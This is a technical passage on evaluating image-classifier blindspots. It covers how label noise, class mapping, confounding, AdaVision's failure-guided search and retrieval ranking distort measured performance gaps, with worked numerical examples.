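Suppose a model is 95% accurate on planes everywhere, including on water, but 10% of the "plane on water" pictures contain no plane. Those pictures count as errors unless the model says "plane" by mistake. If it never does, its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 95% = 85.5%. That is 9.5 points below its accuracy on a correctly labeled comparison set, even though the model has no blindspot.

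Now suppose every picture contains a plane, but 25% of the planes are on a runway instead of on water. If the model is 95% accurate on ordinary planes and 65% accurate on planes on water, the true gap is 30 points. Its measured accuracy on these pictures is 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 95% = 72.5%, so the measured gap is 22.5 points, which understates the blindspot.

A search can easily produce both kinds at once. Let *A* be the accuracy on other images of the class, *g* the true gap, *e* the share of targeted images without the object and *m* the share that show the object outside the subgroup. If the comparison set is clean, then

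$$\text{measured gap} = eA + (1-e-m)\,g.$$

The first term is the false gap from missing objects. The second is the true gap, diluted by every image that doesn't belong. With *A* at 95%, the formula gives:

| True gap | 10% lack the object | 25% outside the subgroup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 30 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 29 |

The measured gap in the bottom right corner is almost correct only because the two faults nearly cancel. Fixing just one of them can therefore make the measurement worse. A researcher who checks only the images the model got wrong will find nearly all the pictures without planes but miss most of the planes on runways, which the model got right. Removing only the pictures without planes moves the measured gap from 29 points to about 22, further from the true 30. It is safer to check every image, whatever the model's answer.

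The comparison set has label noise too, and if equal shares of both sets lack the object, the noise creates no false gap. Unequal shares can create one, and they are likely here because fog and darkness hide objects from crowdworkers as well as from classifiers. Collecting more images doesn't correct this error, since it only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

ResNet-50's 9-point accuracy gap for unusual times of day in FOCUS probably reflects something about the model rather than label noise. If ResNet-50 is about 80% accurate in usual settings, label noise alone could explain the gap only if wrong labels were 11 percentage points more common among images with unusual times of day, which is plausible. But CLIP was tested on the same images with the same labels, and its gap for time of day was zero, even though wrong labels would have lowered its accuracy by about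 as much.

The comparison between models is less conclusive for weather and location. Label noise could account for most of CLIP's 17-point drop for weather and 15-point drop for location, but only if the share of pictures without the object were about 20 percentage points higher in unusual settings. That seems unlikely after a round of human labelling, though a smaller difference may well have inflated the drops.

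### How often test labels are wrong

The best evidence on label noise comes from ImageNet, because people have relabelled its test images several times. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) give an older and broader estimate in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had people check them, so their estimate leaves out errors that the algorithm didn't flag.

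The newest relabelling, by Volkov and colleagues, covers all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use as the test set. They judged about 12% of the labels to be wrong. Roughly a third of the wrongly labelled images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and the rest show objects from other ImageNet classes.

Wrong labels are much more common among a model's errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used this relabelling to see what remains when one keeps only the images that classifiers fail:

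| Images kept | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 61% |

Wrong labels systematically make the classifiers look worse than they are. Every good classifier appears to fail on a mislabeled image, while only some fail on a hard one, so selecting images that more classifiers get wrong keeps the mislabeled images and loses the hard ones. Hypotheses drawn from a model's errors start from the same kind of images.

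New images collected from the web also have labeling errors. ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that an older classifier got wrong and that people then judged to clearly show a single object. Guo had one annotator label 200 of them without seeing any model's answers. Among the 140 the annotator could decide on, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet. This suggests that the human selection removed many of the bad labels that selecting for classifier errors must have let in. The evidence is weak, though, because the true share could be from 7% to 37%, depending on how one counts the 60 undecided images.

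ImageNet-Hard is another collection of images that a model misclassified. Even after its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

### When a picture has several right answers

Even with perfect labels, researchers have to decide which of ResNet-50's answers count as correct, because it assigns images to 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of them far narrower than "car" or "ship". Kattakinda and Feizi mapped 226 of these classes to the ten objects in FOCUS.

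Such a mapping can itself create a gap in accuracy. ImageNet has classes for airliners and warplanes but none for seaplanes, and many photographs of planes on water show seaplanes. If the model fails on them, the cause may be the unfamiliar type of aircraft rather than the water. Pictures of seaplanes in flight would help separate the two explanations. Horses pose a different problem, since ImageNet's only class for ordinary horses is "sorrel", the name of a reddish-brown coat. Volkov and colleagues found that class names often misrepresent the images in them, and had their annotators study each class and write a working definition before labelling anything.

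The other 774 classes count as wrong answers, even when they describe something in the picture. For example, labeling a ship at sea "seashore" is an error, although the shore may be in plain view. The location gap is the most susceptible to such errors, because ImageNet has classes for several kinds of place, such as "seashore", "sandbar" and "cliff", but none for fog or night. The gap widens if the model labels a car on a beach "seashore", but it narrows if the model gives a ship that label, because the sea is a ship's usual setting and the error lowers the baseline accuracy.

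One remedy is to let the model choose only among the classes that map to the ten objects. This makes the task easier, sometimes much easier. Guo counted how many of 10,000 ImageNet images a ResNet-50 got wrong, with low confidence, in all ten crops it was shown. The share was 6.9% when the model could choose from all 1,000 classes, but 2.3% when the same model could choose only from the 200 classes that the images belonged to. CLIP has no fixed list of classes and picks from whatever descriptions it receives, so a comparison between CLIP and ResNet-50 is fair only if both choose from equivalent lists.

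Another remedy is to count an answer as correct if it names any object in the picture. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of ImageNet's images, so this often matters. In 71% of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got "wrong", at least one classifier had named something that was present.

The rule for crediting such answers makes a large difference. On the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, Guo first accepted the original label and every class the relabelling had found, and the best model gained 8 points. When Guo accepted only classes that were really in the picture, the same model gained 1 point, because it no longer got credit for matching wrong labels.

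For a test of unusual settings, accepting any visible object can also be too lenient. If a model labels a picture of a horse in a street "traffic light", the label may be correct, but the model has still failed to recognise the horse. Likewise, a harbour camera meant to count ships fails if it reports a seashore. It makes sense to score the pictures both ways, first accepting only the intended object and then accepting any visible one. If the gap disappears under the second method, the model was naming something else in the scene, and if it remains, the model was naming things that weren't there.

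Cropping can reduce the ambiguity. Volkov and colleagues drew a box around each object and expanded it until it was about to touch another box. Each crop contains one labelled object and keeps 82% of the original picture on average, so much of the unusual setting remains. However, the method leaves out objects whose boxes already overlap, so it can't separate a ship from a seashore.

### Why some objects seemed easier at night

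In FOCUS, the models recognised some classes more accurately at night than by day, although darkness should make objects harder to recognise. Kattakinda and Feizi explain this by the mixing of attributes. The day and night pictures also differ in weather and location, so a comparison of all night pictures with all day pictures reflects those differences too.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the car pictures divide as follows:

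| | On a street | Somewhere unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 of 200 (95%) | 195 of 300 (65%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Night | 162 of 180 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 173 of 200 (86.5%) |

The model is less accurate at night than during the day, both on streets and elsewhere, but its overall accuracy is 9.5 points higher at night. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the night pictures show streets, where the model does well, while most of the day pictures show cars in odd places. Location is a confounder here because it is related to both the time of day and the model's accuracy.

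Searching with one phrase at a time makes such a pattern likely. A search for "car at night" mostly finds cars in ordinary places, while a search for "car on water" mostly finds daytime pictures, because people take most of their photographs by day. Unusual places are therefore more common among the daytime images than among the night ones.

The same mixing can distort the gaps for whole attributes. CLIP's gap of zero for time of day might mean that darkness doesn't reduce its accuracy. It might also be an average of classes that are harder at night and classes that only seem easier because their night pictures are otherwise ordinary. And if snowy pictures tend to come from unusual locations, part of the weather gap is due to location.

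The usual correction is to compare day and night pictures of cars in the same kind of location and the same weather. In the example, this gives a gap of 5 points on streets and 10 points elsewhere. If the two gaps are averaged using each location's share of all 700 pictures as its weight, the adjusted gap is about 7 points, now in the expected direction.

The correction requires many images. The 10-point gap in unusual places is based on only 20 night pictures, fewer than the 40 that gave an imprecise estimate for tench. Even a modest scheme with two times of day, five kinds of weather and seven locations has 70 combinations per object, or 700 for ten objects. If the 20,813 images in FOCUS were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, but search results are uneven, so some would have fewer. A researcher testing one suspected blindspot does better to search for the missing combination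 directly, for example "car on a beach at night", and to collect matching daytime pictures with an otherwise identical query.

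## Searching for failures, then testing on fresh images: AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool for people who don't yet know which failures to look for. Someone who searches for "car on a beach at night", by contrast, has already thought of beaches and darkness. AdaVision uses the model's failures to guide the search, so a user who starts with ordinary brooms soon sees mostly brooms that the model gets wrong. This helps users form hypotheses, but it also inflates the failure rate, so the researchers measured the rates again on images that had played no part in the search.

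### Letting the failures steer

The user starts by typing a description, such as "a person holding a broom". CLIP turns the description into a vector, and AdaVision fetches the images with the nearest vectors from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. AdaVision then runs the model under test on each image and shows the user the image with the model's answer. The user marks each one as a pass, a fail or off-topic. LAION-5B's makers have since withdrawn the original version of the collection.

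From the second round on, the query combines the words with pictures. AdaVision takes a few on-topic images, preferring ones the model got wrong, and forms a weighted average of their vectors. The new query lies between this average and the vector for the words:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,t \;+\; \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v$$

Here *t* is the vector for the description, *v* is the average of the earlier images' vectors, scaled to length 1, and *θ* is the angle between *t* and *v*. The number *λ* sets how much the images count, from 0, where the query uses only the description, to 1, where it uses only the earlier images.

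The pictures can easily outweigh the words, because CLIP usually places a photograph much closer to similar photographs than to its own caption. Suppose *t* and *v* are 75° apart and *λ* is one half, which gives each a weight of 0.63. A candidate image with a similarity of 0.28 to the words and 0.60 to the earlier failures scores 0.55. Another with similarities of 0.25 and 0.80 scores 0.66, so it ranks higher because it looks more like the failures, although it fits the description less well.

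Small classifiers trained on the user's marks so far then re-rank the results so that images likely to be on-topic and to cause failures come first. The user can also reword the description, for instance after noticing that the failures all show brooms half hidden behind a person. When a description stops yielding anything new, GPT-3, a language model, proposes others to try.

### Why the search exaggerates the failure rate

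Suppose 10,000 images match "a person holding a broom". The broom is half hidden in 500 of them, and the model fails on 60% of those. It fails on 2% of the rest, so its failure rate for the whole description is 4.9%. After a few rounds, half of the images on the user's screen may show half-hidden brooms. The model then fails on 31% of the images the user sees, about six times the true rate.

The 31% is still a useful clue. A user who notices the hidden brooms and rewrites the description has found a real blindspot, with a failure rate of 60%. Reporting 31% under the original description would assign the number to the wrong subgroup.

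Re-ranking inflates the rate even without such a hidden subgroup. If ten of the 100 images a query returns are failures, and the classifiers place six of those ten in the top 20, the user sees a failure rate of 30% instead of 10%. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this kind of double dipping.

Statisticians can correct for a search that favours hard cases. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) estimate a model's error from a few labelled examples, drawn mostly from those the model is likely to get wrong. A plain average over these examples would overestimate the error, so they give less weight to examples that were more likely to be drawn. For a single draw from a pool of *N* examples, the weight is 1/(*Nq*), where *q* is the probability of drawing that example. When they draw several, they adjust the weights to account for the examples already drawn.

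In the broom example, a search might draw half its images from the 500 hidden brooms. It then picks each of them with probability 0.001, ten times the probability under an even draw, so each gets a weight of 0.1. The other images each get a weight of 1.9. The weighted failure rate is 0.5 × 60% × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2% × 1.9 = 4.9%, the true rate.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reach the same precision with fewer labels. They use another model to predict the label of every image in the pool, which gives a predicted error for each image. They then subtract from each measured error a multiple of the difference between that image's predicted error and the pool average. These corrections average zero over the whole pool, so the estimate stays unbiased if the multiple is fixed, and it varies less when the predictions are good. With the best multiple,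 a correlation of 0.7 between the uncorrected estimate and the correction cuts the variance by about half.

Neither method can correct the failure rate from an AdaVision search. Both need every image in the pool to have some chance of selection, which Ashouritaklimi and colleagues guarantee by mixing in a small amount of uniform sampling. AdaVision shows only the nearest images, so the distant ones have no chance of selection and cannot be given a weight. If those missing images are easier than the rest, reweighting the others will not reveal it.

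### Fifty new images per description

Gao and colleagues used a simpler method, a separate test. For each description, they ran a plain text search, skipped images that users had already seen, and kept the first 50 that matched. They report averages over descriptions, which avoids the bias of singling out the worst result on fresh images.

Skipping the images that users had seen can make the result slightly too favourable to the model. Suppose only 200 images match a rare description and the model fails on 60 of them, a failure rate of 30%. If a user has already seen 60 images, half of them failures, the remaining 140 contain 30 failures, so the fresh test gives a rate of about 21%. With thousands of matching images, the effect is negligible. Near-copies have the opposite effect, because a cropped or resized version of a failure found during the search can be counted as a new image.

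For comparison, Gao and colleagues tested descriptions from the slice discovery method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in *Domino* (2022). They used two versions, which differ in where the candidate phrases come from. They also tested the plain phrase "a photo of a {class}", with the class name filled in. The tests covered six ImageNet classes, and the main model was ViT-H/14, a large classifier that was among the best of its time:

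| Source of the descriptions | ViT-H/14 failures |
|---|---|
| AdaVision users | 28.5% |
| Domino, one version | 8.6% |
| Domino, the other version | 7.3% |
| "a photo of a {class}" | 1.3% |

With the plain phrase as the comparison set, the AdaVision descriptions show a performance gap of 27 points, well over the 20 that Plumb and colleagues required of a blindspot. The baseline failure rate is precise enough for this comparison. It is 1.3%, or four failures in 300 images (50 for each of six classes), with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.5% to 3.4%.

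However, the plain phrase is a very easy baseline. The images nearest to "a photo of a broom" are likely to show a broom clearly and little else, and almost any added detail, such as a person or a room, will make them harder to classify. Domino's descriptions are a more demanding comparison because they also put the object in a particular scene. The gap is still about 20 points against those descriptions.

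Gao and colleagues ran the same comparison on the older ResNet-50, and they report that, overall, AdaVision finds failure rates two to three times as high as error clustering does. The ratio for ViT-H/14 is above three, so the lower end presumably comes from ResNet-50. A smaller ratio doesn't necessarily mean a smaller blindspot, because a weak model that fails on 25% of one set and 50% of another has a ratio of only two but a gap of 25 points.

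### Why Domino's descriptions did so much worse

Domino uses CLIP, or a similar model for other kinds of data, to turn each image in a labelled set into a vector. It then sorts the images into slices whose members have nearby vectors and share a true label and a predicted label. A setting controls how much the labels count relative to closeness. Raising it makes each slice contain mostly one kind of error, but the images within a slice look less alike.

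To describe a slice, Domino averages the vectors of its images and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, leaving what sets the slice apart from other images of that class. From a long list, it then picks the phrase whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. It always picks a phrase, even when the closest one makes no sense.

Gao and colleagues excluded Domino's incoherent descriptions from the comparison, which removed 61.6% of the descriptions from one version of Domino and 33.3% from the other. These shares seem to cover both models together. For ViT-H/14 alone, the exclusion removed roughly half of each version's descriptions and left just under thirty in total. This is reasonable, since nobody can collect images for a phrase that doesn't describe anything, but the 8.6% and 7.3% therefore apply only to Domino's coherent descriptions.

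A coherent description can still fail to identify images that a model often gets wrong. One of Domino's descriptions was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", which is easy to picture and search for, but ViT-H/14 failed on five of the 50 new images (10%, with a Wilson interval from 4% to 21%). The model probably does a little worse on such images than on plain brooms, but the data are only just compatible with a gap of 20 points.

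As with the zebras, the phrase may accurately describe a group of real errors and still fit many images that the model gets right. Domino also had few errors to work from. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a model that is 88% accurate makes about six errors per class, some of which will be labelling mistakes.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, where it identified 36% of the slices, compared with 24% or less for earlier methods. They knew the weak slice in advance because they had built the dataset around it or simulated a model that failed on it. On natural images, the first phrase Domino returned was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. A strong classifier's remaining errors may not fall into groups with a name or a large error rate, both of which a planted slice has by construction.

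The comparison also favours AdaVision because people spent time searching with it, whereas Domino runs without human help. In addition, the AdaVision users searched LAION-5B, the same collection that supplied the test images, so their descriptions may partly reflect what CLIP finds there. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AdaVision's descriptions identify real weaknesses than that AdaVision outperforms Domino.

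### What counts as a failure

Gao and colleagues counted an answer as a pass if it named any object in the picture, the kind of rule Volkov and colleagues call "permissive". If the woman with the broom is sitting in a rocking chair, the answer "rocking chair" passes, so the 10% is a lower limit on how often the model fails to output "broom".

The rule affects some descriptions more than others, because a kitchen may have ten right answers while a close-up of a broom on a bare floor has one. Since the rule can only turn failures into passes, it can't have produced AdaVision's 28.5%. But it may have lowered Domino's figures more than AdaVision's if Domino's descriptions mention more objects.

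The rule also makes it hard to hide the prediction from the person who checks it, because a labeller normally has to know that the model predicted "rocking chair" to decide whether that answer is valid. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how much such knowledge sways people. They asked annotators to classify objects in photographs, usually showing them a proposed class but showing none for a small sample. In some datasets, including the kitchen objects of the COCO collection, annotators chose the proposed class more often when they could see it. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the effect was weak or absent.

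Labellers who lean towards the displayed answer will mark doubtful cases as correct, which lowers the measured failure rate. A user looking for failures may lean against it. Seeing the model's answer can also help a labeller correct a mistake. Volkov and colleagues cite a case study in which annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, and accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Some of those changes were surely improvements, but they also show that seeing the prediction can change a large share of the disputed labels.

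A study can keep the permissive rule while hiding the model's prediction from labellers. Labellers can list the objects they see, and a program can check whether the prediction is on the list. This takes longer, and people will overlook small objects. A quicker option is to ask "Is there a rocking chair in this picture?" and mix in questions about objects the model didn't name, so that the labeller can't tell which question contains the prediction. Labellers could also mark the most noticeable objects, which would allow a stricter score alongside the permissive one. Volkov and colleagues did this for ImageNet, with a "dominant" tag for objects that a person notices at once.

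### The same descriptions on Google Images

LAION-5B might have contained something that made the AdaVision descriptions look worse than they are. Users had tuned their words to that collection, and CLIP had ranked the results, with whatever preferences its ranking has. Gao and colleagues therefore collected images for the same descriptions from Google as well, as part of an experiment in which they tried to repair the model. They fine-tuned ViT-H/14, which means that they trained it a little further, on images from the AdaVision searches. They then tested it on images it had not seen:

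| Accuracy on the AdaVision descriptions | LAION-5B | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| After generic fine-tuning | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| After fine-tuning on AdaVision images | 91.2% | 90.6% |

Before the repair, the model was only four points more accurate on the Google images than on those from LAION-5B. If its accuracy on plain photographs from Google is the same 98.7% as on those from LAION-5B, the gap is 22 points on Google and 26 on LAION-5B. A quirk of LAION-5B or of CLIP's ranking can therefore explain at most a small part of the failures. An accuracy of 95% on the Google images would have suggested that the users had found a weakness in the collection rather than in the model.

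The agreement is less informative about faults that both sources share. Both draw on the public web, probably with some images in common, and both rank images by how well they match the search text. The same pass rule also applies to both. If people usually photograph a certain scene from far away, the object will be tiny in either source. New photographs taken for the test would be a more independent check than images from a second search engine.

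The repair figures are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because generic fine-tuning, which did not use the AdaVision images, gave about half of the total improvement: 9.9 of 18.6 points on LAION-5B and 6.2 of 13.9 on Google. Extra training on a few classes can make a model more likely to predict those classes, which by itself improves accuracy on difficult images of them. Only the remaining eight or nine points can be attributed to the particular images that users found.

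### Witches with cauldrons

A repaired model might also have learned a new shortcut. If the training images include witches holding brooms, the model could learn to predict "broom" for any image containing a witch. Its accuracy on "witch holding a broom" would then be very high, even on new images and in both sources.

Gao and colleagues checked for this with control descriptions, such as "microwave in kitchen" and "witch with cauldron", which keep the setting but change the object. A model that had learned to identify brooms by the witch would call the cauldron picture a broom. The paper gives the repaired model's accuracy on the controls as 91.9% in one place and 91.2% in another, about the same as on the repaired descriptions. If the model generally answered from the setting, its average would be much lower, but the average could still hide a failure on a single control.

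Control descriptions are just as useful when nobody intends to repair the model. Suppose a classifier fails on witches with brooms. If it also fails on witches with cauldrons, the problem is probably the costume, the dim light or the style of the pictures rather than the brooms. If it recognises the cauldrons, the problem is brooms, or brooms in that setting. An ordinary comparison set of plain broom photographs can't separate these cases, because it changes the setting and keeps the object.

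A control works only if the original object is absent. One of the controls was "black tea no lemon", and CLIP handles the word "no" badly. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, report that models of this type typically fail to distinguish "a plain blue shirt with no logos" from a shirt with logos. A search for tea without lemon may therefore return many pictures of tea with lemon. If a labeller accepts such a picture and the model answers "lemon", the permissive rule counts it as a pass, and the control misses the error it was meant to catch.

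Sammani and colleagues report that multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input, are usually good at simple yes-or-no questions about a picture. A researcher could search for "black tea" and have such a model discard every picture with a lemon. Checking by eye is still practical for a control this small.

### Which images the fresh test leaves out

Six classes are a small part of ImageNet's 1,000, and there is no particular reason to expect the same average gap for dog breeds or lorries. For each description, the test uses the 50 highest-ranked on-topic images. These tend to be the clearest examples, and the model may do better or worse on the thousands further down the list. Taking every twentieth result from the first thousand would cover much more of the subgroup for about the same labelling effort, though discarding off-topic images could leave somewhat fewer than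 50.

Complicated descriptions are a harder problem. CLIP may easily find brooms, chairs and women but return few pictures of a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. The labeller then has to go far down the list to find 50, or accept fewer. The same weakness limits the search for hypotheses. If CLIP can't distinguish two kinds of picture, no query will return one without the other, so a blindspot that depends on the difference is hard to find with AdaVision.

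In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) score how well each object in the dataset fits a description of a possible failure, instead of labelling it on-topic or off-topic. A language model proposes the descriptions, some from general knowledge and some from captions of the images, and a multimodal model gives the scores, from 0 to 1. If a description marks a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. The researchers argue that checking for this trend is safer than looking for a high error rate, which can also come from a badly matched group.

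Their main test for such a rise sorts the objects by score, fits a straight line within each of many overlapping windows, and accepts the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. The researchers give five objects as an example of the minimum window size. If five objects have scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and the model gets only the two highest wrong, the slope is 30. A run like that will occur by chance quite often, and taking the steepest of many windows makes it more likely. The researchers also offer a version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It is less sensitive to a few neighbouring errors, but it also uses only images already in the dataset and does not confirm the result on fresh ones.

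## Checking 180 hypotheses: how retrieval changes the verdict

Gao and colleagues tested each AdaVision description on the 50 highest-ranked images that matched it. Choosing the images differently might have given a different failure rate. Johnson and colleagues checked 180 hypotheses in three ways, which gives a sense of how different it might be. They took their images from a held-out part of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects, rather than the web. But they found the images much as one would on the web, by ranking them against a description and working down the list. Unlike with a web search, they knew the model's accuracy on all the images of a class, so they could check whether the top of the list was typical.

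### 180 descriptions of 60 slices

The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to report the objects in a photograph. They used five classes: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. Every test image for a class contained the object, so accuracy here means the share of images in which the model detected it.

Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline each supplied four slices per class, 60 in all. The baseline slices were random samples of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students, all with some training in machine learning, each described 12 slices, so every slice had three descriptions. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described one group on which they thought the model underperformed, and marked the images that belonged to it. They didn't know which method had produced the slice.

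### From a sentence to a set of images

To test a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank the test images of the class by their similarity to the description. They inspected the top 80 and kept the first 40 that matched. If they found fewer than 15 matches, they dropped the hypothesis as untestable. The comparison set was the 100 images most similar to "a photo of [class]". A hypothesis counted as correct if the performance gap between the two sets was more than 20 points.

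Deciding whether an image matches a hypothesis can be hard. For example, one student's hypothesis was "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", and it's unclear whether that includes a family standing at the fence while the giraffe chews. The researchers wrote a labelling guide that settled such questions for each hypothesis. For this one, at least one person had to be in the picture, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth.

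The guide also had to agree with the images that the student had marked as matching, so that the test used the student's meaning of "feeding", not the annotators'. When the annotators applied the guide, they did not know which method had produced the slice or how often the model failed on the images they were selecting. This is stricter than the AdaVision test, where the labeller normally had to see the model's answer. The model's results could still have influenced the guide slightly, because the students could see the red outlines when they marked their images. A student who left out a few pictures because the model got them right could have narrowed the guide's definition.

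A guide for web images would have to cover the object as well as the setting, whereas COCO's labels had already established that each picture contained a giraffe. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that CLIP searches of a large web collection for either real objects or look-alikes often returned a mix of the two, even with carefully worded prompts.

The test images came from the same held-out set as the slices, and Johnson and colleagues don't mention removing the images that students had already seen, so the test may have included some of them. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on a subgroup, but ten of the 40 matching images are errors from the original slice. If the model gets 24 of the other 30 right, its measured accuracy is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Such overlap is easier to avoid in a web collection of billions of images.

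### About half the hypotheses were correct

The researchers could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those were correct:

| Source of the slices | Written | Testable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 60 | 51 | 18 (35%) |
| PlaneSpot | 60 | 41 | 20 (49%) |
| Domino | 60 | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| All | 180 | 136 | 70 (51%) |

(The counts for each method follow from the published percentages and standard errors. An appendix gives slightly different ones, which add up to 138.)

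Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). The test assumes the hypotheses are independent, but three people described each slice and each person wrote twelve descriptions, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Still, Domino's lead over the baseline is 38 points, and it remained significant at every threshold the researchers tried from 10 to 40 points.

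Excluding the untestable hypotheses makes the slice discovery methods look slightly better. It removes 35 of their 120 hypotheses but only 9 of the baseline's 60, perhaps because people describe a coherent slice more specifically and specific images are harder to find. Of all the hypotheses the students wrote, 53% were found correct for Domino, 33% for PlaneSpot and 30% for the baseline. An untestable hypothesis may be true, but an engineer can't do much with it until someone finds images to test it.

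The students found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched more of the images (about 13 of 20, compared with 9). But as in the zebra example, a good match did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06 (p = 0.60). Among the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the testable hypotheses from these two methods.

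The verdict on a slice also depends on who describes it. The three students all wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they wrote three different descriptions for 30% of the slices.

Newer methods are still mostly evaluated without this test. *CB-SLICE*, for instance, scores a method by how many of the ten most typical images in a slice belong to an already known weak group. A high score doesn't show that a person looking at the slice would form a correct hypothesis.

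### Fifteen images against a 20-point threshold

According to Zhang and colleagues, slice discovery traditionally defines an error slice by such a threshold on the performance gap. With few images, a fixed threshold gives unreliable verdicts. Suppose the model is 88% accurate on the comparison set, as it was for airplanes and for broccoli. With 15 targeted images, the hypothesis counts as correct if the model gets at most ten of them right, since ten is 66.7%, a gap of 21 points, and eleven is 73.3%, a gap of only 15. The probability of a "correct" verdict is then:

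| True gap | With 15 images | With 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 22% | 8% |
| 20 points | 55% | 53% |
| 30 points | 83% | 92% |

With 15 images, a model with a true gap of 10 points, half the threshold, would fail the test more than one time in five, and a model with a serious 30-point gap would pass one time in six. The table understates the noise because it ignores the uncertainty in the 88%, which was estimated from 100 images.

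Collecting 40 images helps when the gap is well away from the threshold, but not when it is right at the threshold. In that case it is more honest to report an interval. If the model gets ten of 15 images right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 85%, so the sensible verdict is "undecided". Johnson and colleagues had 136 verdicts to average, so many of the mistaken verdicts would have cancelled out, which can't happen when someone tests a single suspected blindspot.

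### The top of the list is usually easier

Besides this noise, the ranking adds a bias. The researchers compared the model's accuracy on the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest for each class name with its accuracy on all the test images of the class:

| Class | Top 100 | All images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88% | 76% | +12 |
| Train | 81% | 73% | +8 |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% | +15 |
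| Skis | 62% | 74% | −12 |
| Broccoli | 88% | 58% | +30 |

They attribute this to CLIP favouring iconic views, in which nothing blocks the object. The best match for "a photo of broccoli" probably shows a large green head, while much of the broccoli in everyday photographs is cut up and covered in sauce. They don't explain why skis show the opposite effect. Perhaps "a photo of skis" favours pictures of the equipment alone, whereas the model learned to recognise skis mostly from photos of people standing on them in the snow.

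The direction of the bias therefore can't be assumed, though it is usually toward easier images. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, found the same tendency in generated images that people had checked to see which still showed the right object. They generated pictures of ImageNet classes with increasing amounts of snow and other changes, then had to discard those in which the object had become unrecognisable. A filter based on CLIP's similarity to the class name removed 90% of the bad pictures, but also 36% of the good ones. A filter that also compared each picture with its unaltered original removed about as many bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones.

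The good pictures the CLIP filter threw away were disproportionately hard to classify. As the changes grew stronger, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on pictures that passed the filter than on pictures people had approved. A researcher using that filter would have underestimated the model's weakness.

### Ranking by contrast

Ordinary ranking has another fault when every candidate already contains the object. For "a photo of a giraffe with zebras", much of the similarity score reflects the giraffe, so a splendid giraffe with no zebra can outrank a picture with both. Johnson and colleagues therefore tried contrastive retrieval, which asks how much better an image fits the description than it fits the class name alone. If $s_h$ is the image's similarity to the description, $s_c$ its similarity to the class prompt and $t$ a fixed scale, the score is

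$$\frac{e^{s_h/t}}{e^{s_h/t}+e^{s_c/t}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_h-s_c)/t}}.$$

The order therefore depends only on the difference $s_h - s_c$. Three invented images show the effect:

| Image | $s_h$ | $s_c$ | $s_h - s_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large giraffe, no zebra | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Large giraffe beside a zebra | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Distant giraffe among zebras | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Ordinary ranking puts the image of a giraffe without a zebra in second place. Contrastive ranking rightly moves it to the bottom, but also moves the distant giraffe to the top, because subtracting $s_c$ favors images that look less like a typical giraffe.

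The researchers saw both effects when they tried the two rankings on five hypotheses, one per class, with 80 images each:

| | Ordinary ranking | Contrastive ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Images that matched the description | 48% | 75% |
| Accuracy on all retrieved images | 65% | 35% |
| Accuracy on the matching images | 47% | 30% |

Contrastive ranking clearly saves labelling work. But the model's accuracy on the matching images differs by 17 points between the two rankings, almost as much as the 20-point threshold, even though the images all fit the same description. Ordinary ranking probably returns unusually easy examples and contrastive ranking unusually hard ones. If so, the true accuracy is somewhere between the two figures, but we can't tell where from only five hypotheses.

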